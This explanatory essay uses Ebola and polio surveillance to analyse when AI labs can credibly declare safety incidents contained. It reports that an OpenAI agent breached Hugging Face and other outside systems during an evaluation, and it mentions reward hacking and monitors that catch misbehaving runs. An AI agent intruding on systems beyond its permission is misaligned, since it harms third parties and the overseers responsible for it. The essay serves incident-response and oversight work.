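# When an AI lab can credibly declare a safety incident contained

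## What "contained" can mean

An all-clear is a public or internal statement that an incident is contained, resolved or over. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, issue all-clears about break-ins to their systems, unintended model behavior, and customers who use models for crime. When a lab issues one, engineers lift restrictions and stop searching, and customers decide whether they need to change their passwords. Labs have had to revise some all-clears within weeks, and a few within days.

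Much of the difficulty is that recovery often takes longer than a company can stay silent, so it speaks while it is still finding things out. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance on security incidents from NIST, the US standards institute. It notes that organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two when the previous edition appeared in 2012, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

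On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) made the announcement while its review was still running, and later added that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done. On July 28 the company reported no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, and Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took this update to describe an isolated event. A month later OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI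 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the August material described access to other outside systems, and an alert on June 27 after which on-call staff had let the evaluation continue. This doesn't prove that the July statement was untrue when OpenAI made it, because the statement described the results of an unfinished search.

The value of the statement "we found no evidence" depends on the search's coverage, which is the share of possible locations examined, and its surveillance sensitivity, which is the probability that monitoring would detect a problem if one were present. Suppose a lab has examined a fifth of its machines with a monitor that detects half the faults it is meant to detect. A fault on one machine, equally likely to be any of them, would go undetected nine times in ten, and the lab could still truthfully report that it had found no evidence.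 Epidemiologists have a formula for how much a clean search proves and, for Ebola, a fixed wait of 42 days after the last case, but AI labs have no shared rule of either kind.

### Four claims in one word

The word "contained" can stand for any of four claims:

- The activity has stopped.
- The lab knows the scope, meaning everything the incident touched: systems, data, people, model versions and time span.
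- The lab has removed the cause.
- Recurrence is unlikely.

A lab can stop an incident without knowing its scope. Suppose a lab rents out an AI agent that maintains customers' software. On Monday an engineer notices that the agent has been pasting a customer's passwords into a public forum while asking for help with an error. She switches the agent off and the posting stops. She knows of one forum and one customer, but the agent had also posted five other customers' passwords on two other forums.

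By Wednesday her team has read every log and has a full list of the forums, customers and passwords involved. But the agent's standing instructions still contain the line that caused the incident, which tells it to seek help online and include the complete error output. If anyone restarted the agent, it would do the same again. On Friday the team deletes the line, and in repeated tests the agent does not post passwords. However, strangers copied the passwords while they were publicly visible, and half the customers have not changed theirs. If one of those strangers logs in the following week, the lab has a flare-up, which is new activity from the same incident after an all-clear.

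The posting stopped everywhere because one switch controlled the agent. No single switch stops an intruder inside a network. The lab can see only that the activity has stopped where it is looking, so its claim that the intrusion has stopped can be no more reliable than its knowledge of which systems the intruder has reached. A claim about recurrence is a forecast, and it means little without a time span and a rough probability.

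Scope also depends on whose systems are counted. In the Hugging Face case, the agents used a foothold on Modal, a cloud company that runs other firms' code. Fortune (2026) quoted a reworded account in which Modal's own infrastructure "was not compromised in any way" and the opening was in code that a Modal customer was running. Both claims can be true, so whether Modal is safe and whether its customers are safe need separate answers.

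### Containment as an early stage

Security teams divide incident handling into detection, containment, eradication, recovery and review. NIST's 2012 edition drew the process as a circle that began with preparation. Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with six continuing functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which still include the older stages. Containment and eradication both fall under Respond.

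During detection, staff monitor systems for suspicious events and analyse whether those events amount to an incident. Containment, in NIST's definition, "refers to preventing the expansion of an incident". Staff might quarantine malicious software or move an infected machine to an isolated network. During eradication, they remove whatever the intruder left behind to get back in, disable breached accounts and fix every vulnerability that the intruder exploited. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, check them for signs of compromise before returning them to use, and monitor their performance. Organisations used to leave review until the end, but Nelson and colleagues now want them to share many lessons as soon as they identify them.

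A company that reports containment is therefore telling the public that it has reached the second of five stages and that the damage is not spreading. The entry point may still be open, and the containment measure may be short-lived. Nelson and colleagues, for example, include an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours.

They treat scope as part of an incident's "magnitude" and call it one of the hardest things to determine. Responders should look for traces on the machines they know the intruder targeted and on other potential targets too. If responders skip this or do it superficially, the incident may continue indefinitely elsewhere without the organisation's knowledge, and the team may honestly but wrongly declare it contained.

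One of the outcomes listed in the guidance is that the organisation declares the end of recovery "based on criteria". The only recommendation attached to that outcome is to write an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. The guidance leaves the criteria to each organisation, which is reasonable in a document for every sector and size of company, but it means a lab cannot justify an all-clear just by citing it.

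The stages come in the same order for AI systems. In the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), containment includes disabling an agent's tools, limiting the rate of requests or returning to an earlier version of the model. Eradication follows, and responders check it by trying to reproduce the attack. That check is weaker for a language model than for ordinary software because, as CoSAI notes in its forensics advice, a model generally does not give exactly the same output twice, even for the same input. One failed attempt to reproduce the attack may be luck, so a team needs many failed attempts before they are good evidence that eradication worked.

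The draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) says that the usual containment methods apply to incidents started by an AI system, but that containment matters more because these incidents can move faster than human responders. Recovery may be far slower, because staff can restore data from a backup in simple cases but have to retrain the model completely in the worst ones.

### Three kinds of AI incident

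At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents by the AI's role in *AI Incident Management* (2026). In one category, the AI system is the object of an attack, such as model theft. In the other, the system is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction causes harm. Examples include a state running cyberattacks through many accounts with an AI provider, and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and left the question open. At the same workshop, Nelson asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) which example incidents would justify new guidance.

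To decide when to give an all-clear, a lab can usefully sort incidents into three kinds by what must be gone before they are over: leaked model weights, a misaligned behaviour or a misuse campaign.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. A leak is over when no copy remains outside the lab's control and no exit route remains open. A lab can find and close an exit route, such as a stolen login or a badly configured server. Copies are harder to find, because copying removes nothing from the lab's own machines and the copy may sit on a disk that the lab will never see. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) observes that a developer's restrictions on a model can only work while the developer controls access to it. After a leak, the lab can still switch off its own service, but this doesn't affect copies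 held elsewhere.

A misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against what its developers or users intended, is contained only when the model no longer has the tendency to act that way when circumstances invite it. Shutting the model down stops the behaviour but leaves the tendency in the weights. The tendency may also be present in other checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. NIST warns in its draft profile that a flaw may exist in previous models too, so building a model without it may be far from trivial. Going back to last month's version is a standard remedy for bad software, but here it may restore a model with the same tendency. No one can inspect a tendency directly, and testers see only what the model does in the situations they thought to try.

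A misuse campaign is over when the people behind it have given up or lost their access and their methods no longer work. Banning an account achieves neither by itself, since the person behind it can open another, and anyone who has learned the method can use it too. The lab also controls only its own service, and much of a misuse campaign takes place outside it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who works with a model to design a dangerous pathogen. If the lab catches this in time, disabling the account may be enough to contain it. If the user has already circulated the design, containment of that incident has failed, though tighter limits on access may still prevent another.

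One incident can be of more than one kind. For Hugging Face, July's breach was an ordinary intrusion, over once the intruder was out and the way in was closed. The breach also raised a question for OpenAI about how its models behave. Hugging Face could have correctly declared the breach contained on its own systems while OpenAI had no grounds to declare it contained.

### The cost of speaking too early or too late

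An early all-clear removes precautions while they are still needed. Staff go back to other work, the lab restarts what it had paused, and the extra monitoring that CoSAI recommends during recovery ends. That monitoring would have caught a recurrence, so without it the lab is also less likely to discover its mistake. Outside the lab, people who believe the statement leave passwords unchanged and systems unsearched. Customers, other companies whose systems the incident touched, and in the gravest cases the public suffer most of the harm.

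A late all-clear prolongs restrictions that are no longer useful. The lab loses revenue, and its customers lose a service they may have built their own products on. O'Brien and colleagues single out safety-critical users, such as emergency services, who may need a fallback system immediately. If the lab treats its statement as all or nothing and says little until it is certain, another developer with the same flaw, or a company with the same intruder in its network, waits weeks for a warning it could have used on the first day. However, in slides from the same NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

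A lab can avoid some of this conflict by making the four claims separately. It can announce today that the activity has stopped and that it does not yet know the scope, which warns others without implying that the danger has passed. Separating the claims does not remove the trade-off Nelson and colleagues describe between returning quickly to normal operation and investigating thoroughly. A lab that wipes a machine to get it running again may destroy the only record of where the intruder went next.

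The right time to lift restrictions depends on whose losses are counted. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is still live, *E* the extra harm from lifting the restrictions if it is, and *L* the loss from keeping them another week if it is not. Lifting them is better when *pE* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is below *L*/(*L* + *E*). If *E* is 99 times *L*, the restrictions should stay until the chance of a live incident falls below 1 per cent. But suppose the lab bears all of *L* and only a tenth of *E*, because the remaining harm falls on outsiders. Counting only its own losses, it would lift the restrictions at about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but a lab that counts only its own losses will accept too high a risk whenever it bears a larger share of the loss from waiting than of the harm from lifting restrictions too soon.

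Several pressures push labs that way. O'Brien and colleagues list lost income, damage to reputation and customers leaving for rivals, who may be less cautious and gain from a competitor's pause. They also warn that service contracts that promise uptime or resolution times can pressure a developer to put a dangerous model back into use. A lab that expects its error to be discovered has reason to wait, because a public retraction is embarrassing. But the lab usually controls the logs and the model, and employs the staff who could discover the error.

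## Ebola: waiting 42 days after the last case

An Ebola outbreak officially ends once 42 days have passed without a new case. The World Health Organization (WHO) used this rule in West Africa in 2015 and 2016, at the end of an epidemic with more than 28,000 reported cases, and had to declare Liberia free of the disease four times. In November 2026, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Kenya and Nigeria were counting down their 42 days, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and its outbreak showed no sign of ending.

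### How the count works

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill with it or has died of it. Symptoms appear 2 to 21 days after infection, and doctors do not consider people infectious until they have symptoms. So once the last patient can no longer infect anyone, everyone that patient did infect should fall ill within 21 days. Waiting 42 days, twice that long, leaves time for another round of infections to appear if health workers missed someone in the first.

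*The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* (Coltart, Lindsey and colleagues, 2017) describes when the 42-day count began in West Africa. If the last patient recovered, the count began after two negative blood tests taken at least 48 hours apart. If the patient died, it began the day after the burial. Any new case reset the count to zero.

Health workers had to keep searching throughout the 42 days. They looked for cases around known patients, tested the bodies of people who died in the community, screened blood donors and offered survivors tests of their semen. Heightened surveillance then continued for another 90 days because a traveller might bring the virus back, a survivor might pass it on through sex, health workers might have missed a chain of infections, or the virus might cross over from animals again. After that, clinics were to keep reporting suspected cases indefinitely.

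Two authorities can apply the same 42-day rule to an outbreak and declare it over on different days. Uganda's health ministry declared its outbreak over on July 28, 2026, having counted from June 16. PBS's *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak* (2026) quoted the ministry as saying that all identified contacts had completed 21 days of follow-up without further transmission. The ministry had counted only infections acquired inside the country, according to TravelHealthPro's *Ebola disease in Uganda* (2026). But another patient, an imported case according to The Hippocratic Post's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak* (2026), had left care just 12 days before the declaration. WHO's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) started the 42 days from that patient's discharge on July 16, and WHO's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion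 of 42-day countdown* (2026) announced the end of the outbreak on August 27. The ministry and WHO both used a 42-day wait but disagreed about whether someone infected abroad belonged to Uganda's outbreak.

### West Africa's flare-ups

Liberia's last known patient had been in isolation for 30 days when, on March 20, 2015, a laboratory confirmed Ebola in a woman in Monrovia. Her only known link to the disease was unprotected sex with a survivor, according to *Possible Sexual Transmission of Ebola Virus* (Christie, Davies-Wayne and colleagues, 2015). She infected nobody else, and WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola on May 9, the day after the paper came out. The authorities therefore had good reason to think that a recovered man could restart the epidemic, a risk the 42-day count could not account for.

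Four Ebola flare-ups followed declarations that transmission had ended in Liberia and Guinea. WGBH's *West Africa Is Finally Declared Ebola Free for Now* (2016) dates Liberia's second declaration to September 2015, and WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015) records Guinea's first.

| All-clear | Flare-up | Likely source | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, May 9, 2015 | June 2015: six confirmed cases near Monrovia | A survivor in Liberia | Recovered patients infect nobody |
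| Liberia, September 2015 | November 2015: three members of one Monrovia family | A survivor carrying the virus long after illness | Recovered patients infect nobody |
| Guinea, December 29, 2015 | March 2016: a cluster in the village of Koropara | A survivor, possibly through sex | Recovered patients infect nobody |
| Liberia, January 14, 2016 | April 2016: a woman arriving from Guinea, and her two sons | Travel from Guinea | No infected person enters the country |

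The June 2015 cluster may also have violated the assumption that health workers know who has been infected. According to the review *Persistence and Sexual Transmission of Filoviruses*, the virus differed by a single letter of its genetic code from a strain that had circulated in another community nine months earlier. A virus passing from person to person for nine months would normally have changed more, so this one had probably lain dormant in someone. One woman had lived in both communities and had had mild symptoms and a miscarriage before she moved. If she was the source, the outbreak's records may never have listed her as a patient.

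On January 14, 2016, Liberia completed its 42-day count for the third time, and for the first time all three of the worst-hit countries were free of known cases. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) announced that all known chains of transmission had stopped but that WHO expected more flare-ups. The next day a laboratory confirmed a new case in Sierra Leone. This was embarrassing, but it did not make the statement false, because WHO had not claimed that recurrence was unlikely. Sierra Leone's flare-up ended on March 17, and WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016) declared Liberia's outbreak over for the fourth and last time on June 9.

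In *Ebola Virus Infection Associated with Transmission from Survivors*, Den Boon, Marston and colleagues (2019) later identified 13 events in which survivors restarted transmission, at least five of them probably through sex. Researchers had isolated infectious virus from semen 82 days after a patient's symptoms began, and had found its genetic material after 531 days. More than 10,000 people survived the epidemic, so 13 events is roughly one for every 800 survivors, although the list is probably incomplete. With that many survivors, a few infections were close to certain even though any one survivor was unlikely to infect anyone.

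The 90 days of surveillance did not prevent the flare-ups and did not always catch them promptly. In 10 of the 13 events, health workers recognised Ebola only from a dead body or after earlier suspicious deaths. Eight of the people infected had seen a health provider before anyone tested them. Still, once a case was found, teams traced and isolated contacts, and most clusters ended after at most one further round of infection. The response capacity was still in place, which would not have been true if the response had ended on day 42. But longer surveillance would still have had gaps, since in two events the survivor had recovered more than a year before.

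### How much confidence 42 days buys

WHO's rule sets a date for declaring an outbreak over but doesn't give the probability that it is over. Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020) estimated that probability with simulations in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*. They generated 100 outbreaks for each scenario, with properties taken from the West African epidemic. The main setting was the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. It was 1.7 while an outbreak grew, 1 at the peak, and between 0.3 and 0.9 during the decline.

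Djaafara and colleagues then estimated how many cases might have gone undetected between the last detected patient's first symptoms and that patient's death or recovery. If health workers detect each case with probability *p*, the chance that they detect none of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they detect half of all cases, for example, and there are three hidden cases, they will miss all three one time in eight. The team combined this probability with the number of cases their simulations predicted, and ran each outbreak forward for 300 days. They calculated their confidence that the outbreak was over on a given day as the share of runs with no cases, reported or not, from that day on. They required 95 per cent confidence to declare the outbreak over.

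After WHO's 42-day wait, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46 per cent in most scenarios. It reached 95 per cent mainly when health workers reported most cases and the last patient had been ill for an unusually long time, two or three weeks. The reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) mattered most, because an unreported patient who infects more people is more likely to keep a chain going. With a reproduction number of 0.6 and no superspreading (a few patients causing most of the infections), reaching 95 per cent took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms if all earlier patients were perfectly isolated, and about 107 days if none were. Superspreading shortened the wait, since most patients then infect nobody.

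Underreporting lengthened the wait when it was counted from death or recovery, particularly after a long illness, which gives hidden cases more time to spread the virus. The reporting rate made almost no difference when the wait was counted from first symptoms. Djaafara and colleagues therefore proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last detected patient's symptoms began, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance before an official declaration that the outbreak was over. They also wanted health authorities to keep re-estimating the reproduction number as cases declined.

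The proposed first date, day 63, is not much later than WHO's. In West Africa, patients died about 8 days after their first symptoms, on average, or recovered after about 15, so WHO's 42-day count would end around day 50 or day 57. Day 63 also falls short of the 95 per cent standard in the scenario that needs at least 72 days. Most of the added confidence comes from the 90 days that follow, and WHO's existing sequence of 42 plus 90 days also exceeded 95 per cent unless the reproduction number was high. The proposal would mainly change what the authorities tell the public at the first date, when they would call the end of the outbreak preliminary.

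The proposal also has a weakness that matters for Liberia. Djaafara and colleagues cite flare-ups that came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after all-clears as evidence that 42 days is too short. But their simulation leaves out sexual transmission and migration, which caused the flare-ups in the table. The four flare-ups all fell within the 90 days and are a good argument for long surveillance, but they are weak evidence that the simulation correctly estimates hidden ordinary transmission.

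### A probability for each outbreak

If the right wait depends on the outbreak, health authorities could drop the fixed number and calculate the end-of-outbreak probability, the chance that no further case will occur. Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, showed how to do this when contact tracers know who infected whom. For each patient *i*, they calculate the chance that this person causes no further cases, and then multiply the results together:

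P(over) = ∏ [1 − *q*(1 − *F*(*t* − *tᵢ*))]^(*k* + *aᵢ*), where *q* = *R*/(*R* + *k*)

Here *R* is the reproduction number, and *k* describes superspreading. When *k* is small, a few patients cause most infections. Patient *i* fell ill on day *tᵢ* and has infected *aᵢ* known people so far. *F* is the share of infections in which the newly infected person falls ill within the given number of days after their infector did.

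Bradbury and colleagues tried the method on a 2017 outbreak of eight cases in Likati, in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On April 17, the only case so far had occurred 21 days earlier. They set *R* at 0.95 and *k* at 0.18, which makes *q* 0.84. About 23 per cent of the intervals between linked cases are longer than 21 days, so the bracket is 0.81, and 0.81 to the power 0.18 is 0.96. If tracers had already linked five infections to this patient, the exponent would have been 5.18 and the result about a third, even before counting the risk from those five people. Someone who has infected five others is probably an efficient spreader, so three quiet weeks are less reassuring.

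Seven more cases followed the estimate of 0.96. By May 2, after six of them, the estimate had fallen to 0.004. Bradbury and colleagues accept that this may have been an unlikely event, but their values for *R* and *k* may also not have fit Likati. They also assume that health workers record every case, which is least plausible at the start of an outbreak, before anyone has organised a search. The method did better after the last case. The probability passed 0.99 on June 22, ten days before the official declaration, and was 0.998 on the day of the declaration.

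Full records of who infected whom are rare in large outbreaks. Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, removed the need for them by sampling many possible chains of infection and averaging the results, with more weight on the likelier chains. They treat the decision as a balance between the burden of continued measures and the risk of resurgence. If the authorities had accepted a 1 per cent risk of further cases, they could have declared the end of the Likati outbreak 12 days earlier than they did, and the end of the 130-case 2020 outbreak in Équateur province 23 days earlier. However, Hart and colleagues do not quantify the burden of continued measures or the harm of a resurgence, so the 1 per cent is an illustration.

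These results seem to contradict Djaafara and colleagues, who found 42 days too short. Much of the disagreement is about reporting, because Hart and colleagues assumed that every case had been recorded. In Likati that may have been nearly true by the end of the outbreak. UN Peace Operations' *UN health agency declares end to latest Ebola outbreak in DR Congo* reports that health workers followed more than 580 contacts there, for eight cases. In the Congolese epidemic of 2026, by contrast, 452 of the 720 deaths reported in three weeks of October and November happened outside treatment centres. In a district with so many deaths outside treatment centres, 42 days without a reported case would be much weaker evidence that the outbreak was over.

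*Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* (Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues, 2025) measures how much underreporting delays the date when a response team can leave. It uses a 54-case outbreak in Équateur in 2018, where a team arrived on May 8 and left on July 24. At an accepted risk of 5 per cent, checked at the start of each week, the team could have left on July 23 if health workers had reported every case. It would have had to wait until August 6 if they had reported 80 per cent of cases, and until August 27 if they had reported half. Lowering the accepted risk to 1 per cent, with full reporting, would have caused the same two-week delay as 80 per cent reporting.

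They calculated the risk of further cases *if the team left*, assuming that each patient would then infect about 2.8 people, as before the team arrived. A low reproduction number during the response shows that the measures are working, but it is little evidence that transmission will stay low once they stop.

These later calculations don't cover the survivors either. They assume an average of about 15 days between linked cases, which makes intervals of six months negligibly likely. An estimate of 99.8 per cent therefore covers only ordinary transmission, and the risk from survivors has to be added separately. Bradbury and colleagues note that WHO now asks for at least six months of heightened surveillance after an outbreak is declared over. They suggest a two-stage declaration for the calculated probabilities too, with one threshold for declaring the outbreak over and a higher one for ending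 the surveillance.

### What an AI lab can borrow

The 42-day wait is based on a fact about the virus, and a lab that waits 30 days before an all-clear should be able to give a comparable reason for 30. Some parts of an AI incident do provide such a reason. For example, a stolen login that expires after 30 days is useless from then on. But if an automated job that might carry the intruder's code runs only once every three months, a month without trouble doesn't show that the job is safe. The lab also has to know that the incident can't restart in some other way. The 42-day rule didn't cover transmission from Ebola survivors, and AI systems can have an equivalent in leftover material, which OpenAI's agents reused in July 2026.

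The two-stage declaration is easier to copy. A lab can announce a preliminary end and restore part of its service, while keeping the investigators and extra monitoring in place until a final date. It can also state the risk it accepts. Outsiders can dispute and later check a claim such as "over, with a 5 per cent chance of further activity in the next six months", provided the lab also publishes its estimate of surveillance sensitivity. The lab should estimate that risk for the conditions after it lifts its restrictions, as Ogi-Gittins and colleagues did. If a model has been offline for six weeks, those weeks should not count towards the waiting period, because the behaviour could not have recurred during them.

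Intruders and trained dispositions have no equivalent of Ebola's incubation period. An intruder can leave a hidden way back in and use it a year later. Unlike a virus, an intruder can also read the lab's announcement and wait until the monitoring ends. Leaked weights work as well after five years on a disk as they did on the first day.

The number of times a misaligned behaviour could have appeared is more informative than the number of days without it. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 tasks of a particular kind, and customers give it 100 such tasks in 42 days. Even if the tendency is as strong as before, there is a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If customers gave it 30,000 such tasks in a single day, and the monitoring caught every failure, a clean record would be strong evidence that the tendency had weakened, because a model with the original tendency would produce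 such a record only about 5 per cent of the time.

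## Polio in Nigeria: how much a clean search proves

On September 25, 2015, WHO took Nigeria off its list of countries with endemic polio, where the virus circulates continuously. Nigeria had not reported a case of wild polio (as opposed to strains descended from the oral vaccine) since July 24, 2014. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative announced in *WHO Removes Nigeria from Polio Endemic List* that the country had interrupted transmission for the first time, based on 12 months without a new case. Formal certification would follow once all of Africa had gone three years without a case. The polio programme already had two stages, like those proposed for Ebola's 42-day wait, but its first announcement stated as fact that transmission had stopped.

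In August 2016 the government reported that polio had paralysed two children in the northeastern state of Borno, and by late September health workers had found two more cases. Polioviruses mutate as they spread, so the differences between two samples indicate how long ago they shared an ancestor. WHO's *Government of Nigeria reports 2 wild polio cases, first since July 2014* (2016) linked the first two viruses to a strain last detected in Borno in 2011. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) dated the closest known relative to 2013. On either date, the virus had been spreading undetected for years, since before what looked like Nigeria's last case in July 2014. Nigeria went back on the list of polio-endemic countries in September 2016.

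### The places nobody searched

Nigeria looked for polio in two ways. Health workers were supposed to report every child under 15 with sudden limp paralysis so that a laboratory could test the child's stool, and staff collected wastewater at fixed sites. The first method misses most infections. According to *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, type 1 poliovirus, the type found in Borno, paralyses only about one in 200 of the susceptible people it infects, so hundreds of people can catch the virus between one paralysed child and the next.

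In parts of Borno, nobody was looking for polio. The Islamist group Boko Haram had taken over villages and then whole districts, and the fighting had destroyed nearly two thirds of the state's health facilities. Nnadi and colleagues report that polio workers could not work effectively in about half of Borno's settlements for two years, and did no work at all in areas that insurgents held. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023) traces the loss of access using health staff's recollections, food aid records and satellite images. Every district was accessible in 2010 and 2011, the first became inaccessible in 2012, and access was at its worst from 2014 to 2016. Nigeria's clean record therefore coincided with the years when health workers could reach the least of Borno.

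Many people in the programme knew about the closed areas but believed that the populations trapped there were too small and scattered to keep the virus circulating. Nobody had systematically counted them. A satellite estimate from December 2016, after the virus had reappeared, put the number of trapped children under five at about 468,800. Health workers found all four cases in parts of the state they could reach, and they found at least two of them only because the children's families had fled from parts they could not reach.

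The programme's own quality measure had given little warning. Other illnesses can also cause sudden paralysis, so a district that never reports these non-polio cases is probably not looking for paralysed children. The target for countries with endemic polio is to report at least two non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) found that most Nigerian districts had exceeded the target at least tenfold, and that rates stayed high despite the conflict. A district could meet the target with reports from its accessible towns alone, however many of its villages were inaccessible.

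### What Africa had to show before certification

The Africa Regional Commission, a group of 16 experts, decided whether to certify Africa. None of them could have direct responsibility for polio work in the region. The commission described its requirements in *Certifying the interruption of wild poliovirus transmission in the WHO African region* (2020). The main one was at least three years of high-standard surveillance without wild virus in any paralysed patient. The commission also wanted evidence that routine vaccination had improved and that laboratory stocks had been destroyed or securely stored. It treated clean samples from healthy children and wastewater as additional evidence, and asked for data from borders and conflict zones so that "no blind spots remained".

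The three-year wait came from a 1996 model by Eichner and Dietz, who calculated that after about three years without a case, there was a 95 per cent chance that no infections remained. Nightingale and colleagues point out that the model assumed health workers report every paralysed child with polio. How much the wait proved therefore depended on the surveillance during it, which is why the commission required both.

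In Borno the programme recruited informants who lived in the closed areas and had access to a phone. The informants reported paralysed children and guided the children's carers to places where health workers could take samples. Staff also tested healthy children who had escaped from those areas. Soldiers helped to vaccinate in places too dangerous for civilian teams, but by February 2020 they had reached only 57 per cent of their target settlements even once. Analysts used satellite images to work out which settlements still had inhabitants.

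Between September 2016 and January 2020, the estimated number of young children in Borno settlements that vaccinators had not reached fell from about 434,000 to about 48,000. Forbi and colleagues attribute part of this fall to people fleeing these settlements or being freed by the army. The commission certified the region on August 25, 2020, with about a tenth of the original number still unreached. But unlike the programme in 2015, it had an estimate of how many children were unreached, and the informants gave it some surveillance inside areas that vaccinators had not reached.

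### Estimating the sensitivity of a search

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades, because a country that exports cattle must show buyers that its herds are free of disease but cannot test every animal. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe a move towards standards that specify how confident a country must be and let it choose how to search. The usual method for calculating that confidence is the scenario tree, which Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) introduced in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*.

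The analyst divides the population into groups with different risks of infection and assumes that the disease is present at some low level, called the design prevalence. For each group, the analyst then lists everything that has to happen between an infection and a confirmed report, and estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives *d*, the chance that the system detects one infected individual. If a share *v* of the group has the infection and the system covers *N* individuals, its surveillance sensitivity is

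*S* = 1 − (1 − *vd*)^*N*

The search fails only if it fails for every individual. Two independent methods with sensitivities *S*₁ and *S*₂ have a combined sensitivity of 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂), because together they fail only if both fail.

Nightingale and colleagues built such a tree for Nigeria's 774 districts to estimate how likely surveillance was to find the virus in a given month if at least one district had one infection per 100,000 children. An infected child has about a 0.5 per cent chance of paralysis. The team assumed that the health system hears of a paralysed child about 90 per cent of the time, with adjustments for each district. In 2016 staff collected adequate stool samples from about 99 per cent of reported children, and the laboratory detects the virus in 97 per cent of infected samples. At these rates, the system would find about one infected child in 230. For wastewater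 sampling to detect an infection, the child must live near a sampling site and be shedding virus when staff take a sample, the sample must be good enough, and the laboratory must find the virus in it.

Nationally, the two methods together had a sensitivity of only 5 to 9 per cent a month between 2014 and 2016, even though the programme was beating its official targets. The targets measured activity, and most of the sensitivity was lost for reasons they did not capture, such as 199 in 200 infections causing no paralysis.

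An AI lab can draw a similar tree for its own monitoring. Suppose a monitor flags 70 per cent of the runs in which a model misbehaves, staff open half of the flagged runs, and they recognise the problem in 80 per cent of those they open. The sensitivity for one bad run is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, which is lower than the monitor's 70 per cent because a flagged run still counts as a miss if staff misread it or never open it.

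These estimates can be badly wrong. In earlier polio studies that Nightingale and colleagues reviewed, the sensitivity of paralysis reporting ranged from 1 to 30 per cent, partly because the studies defined it differently. In *The use of scenario tree models in support of animal health surveillance*, Delalay, Farra and colleagues examined 67 scenario-tree projects and found that reports often left out important information, which made the results hard to interpret or reproduce.

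### What each clean week adds

Once a lab has an estimate of *S*, it can calculate what a clean record proves. Let *p* be the probability that the problem persists before the search begins. A run of *n* clean weeks can come about in two ways. Either the problem persists and the search missed it every time, which has probability *p*(1 − *S*)ⁿ, or the problem is gone, which has probability 1 − *p*. The chance that it persists after *n* clean weeks is the first as a share of both:

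P(persists) = *p*(1 − *S*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *S*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

If a lab starts out thinking that the problem is as likely to persist as not, so that *p* is 0.5, the results are:

| Weekly sensitivity | After 1 clean week | After 4 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 29% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.16% | under 0.001% |

After four clean weeks, the chance that the problem persists can therefore be 29 per cent or 0.16 per cent, depending on the monitoring. A lab with the weaker monitor would need 29 clean weeks to match four with the stronger one. The starting estimate matters too. If *p* is 0.9, perhaps because two earlier fixes have failed, four clean weeks at 20 per cent sensitivity still leave a 79 per cent chance that the problem persists.

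Nightingale and colleagues used a monthly version of this calculation, also starting from 50 per cent. After the 23 clean months that ended in June 2016, they put the probability that Nigeria was free of wild type 1 virus at 85 per cent. The formula above gives 84 per cent if sensitivity is a constant 7 per cent a month. For August 2020, when the commission certified Africa, Nightingale and colleagues put the probability at 98 per cent.

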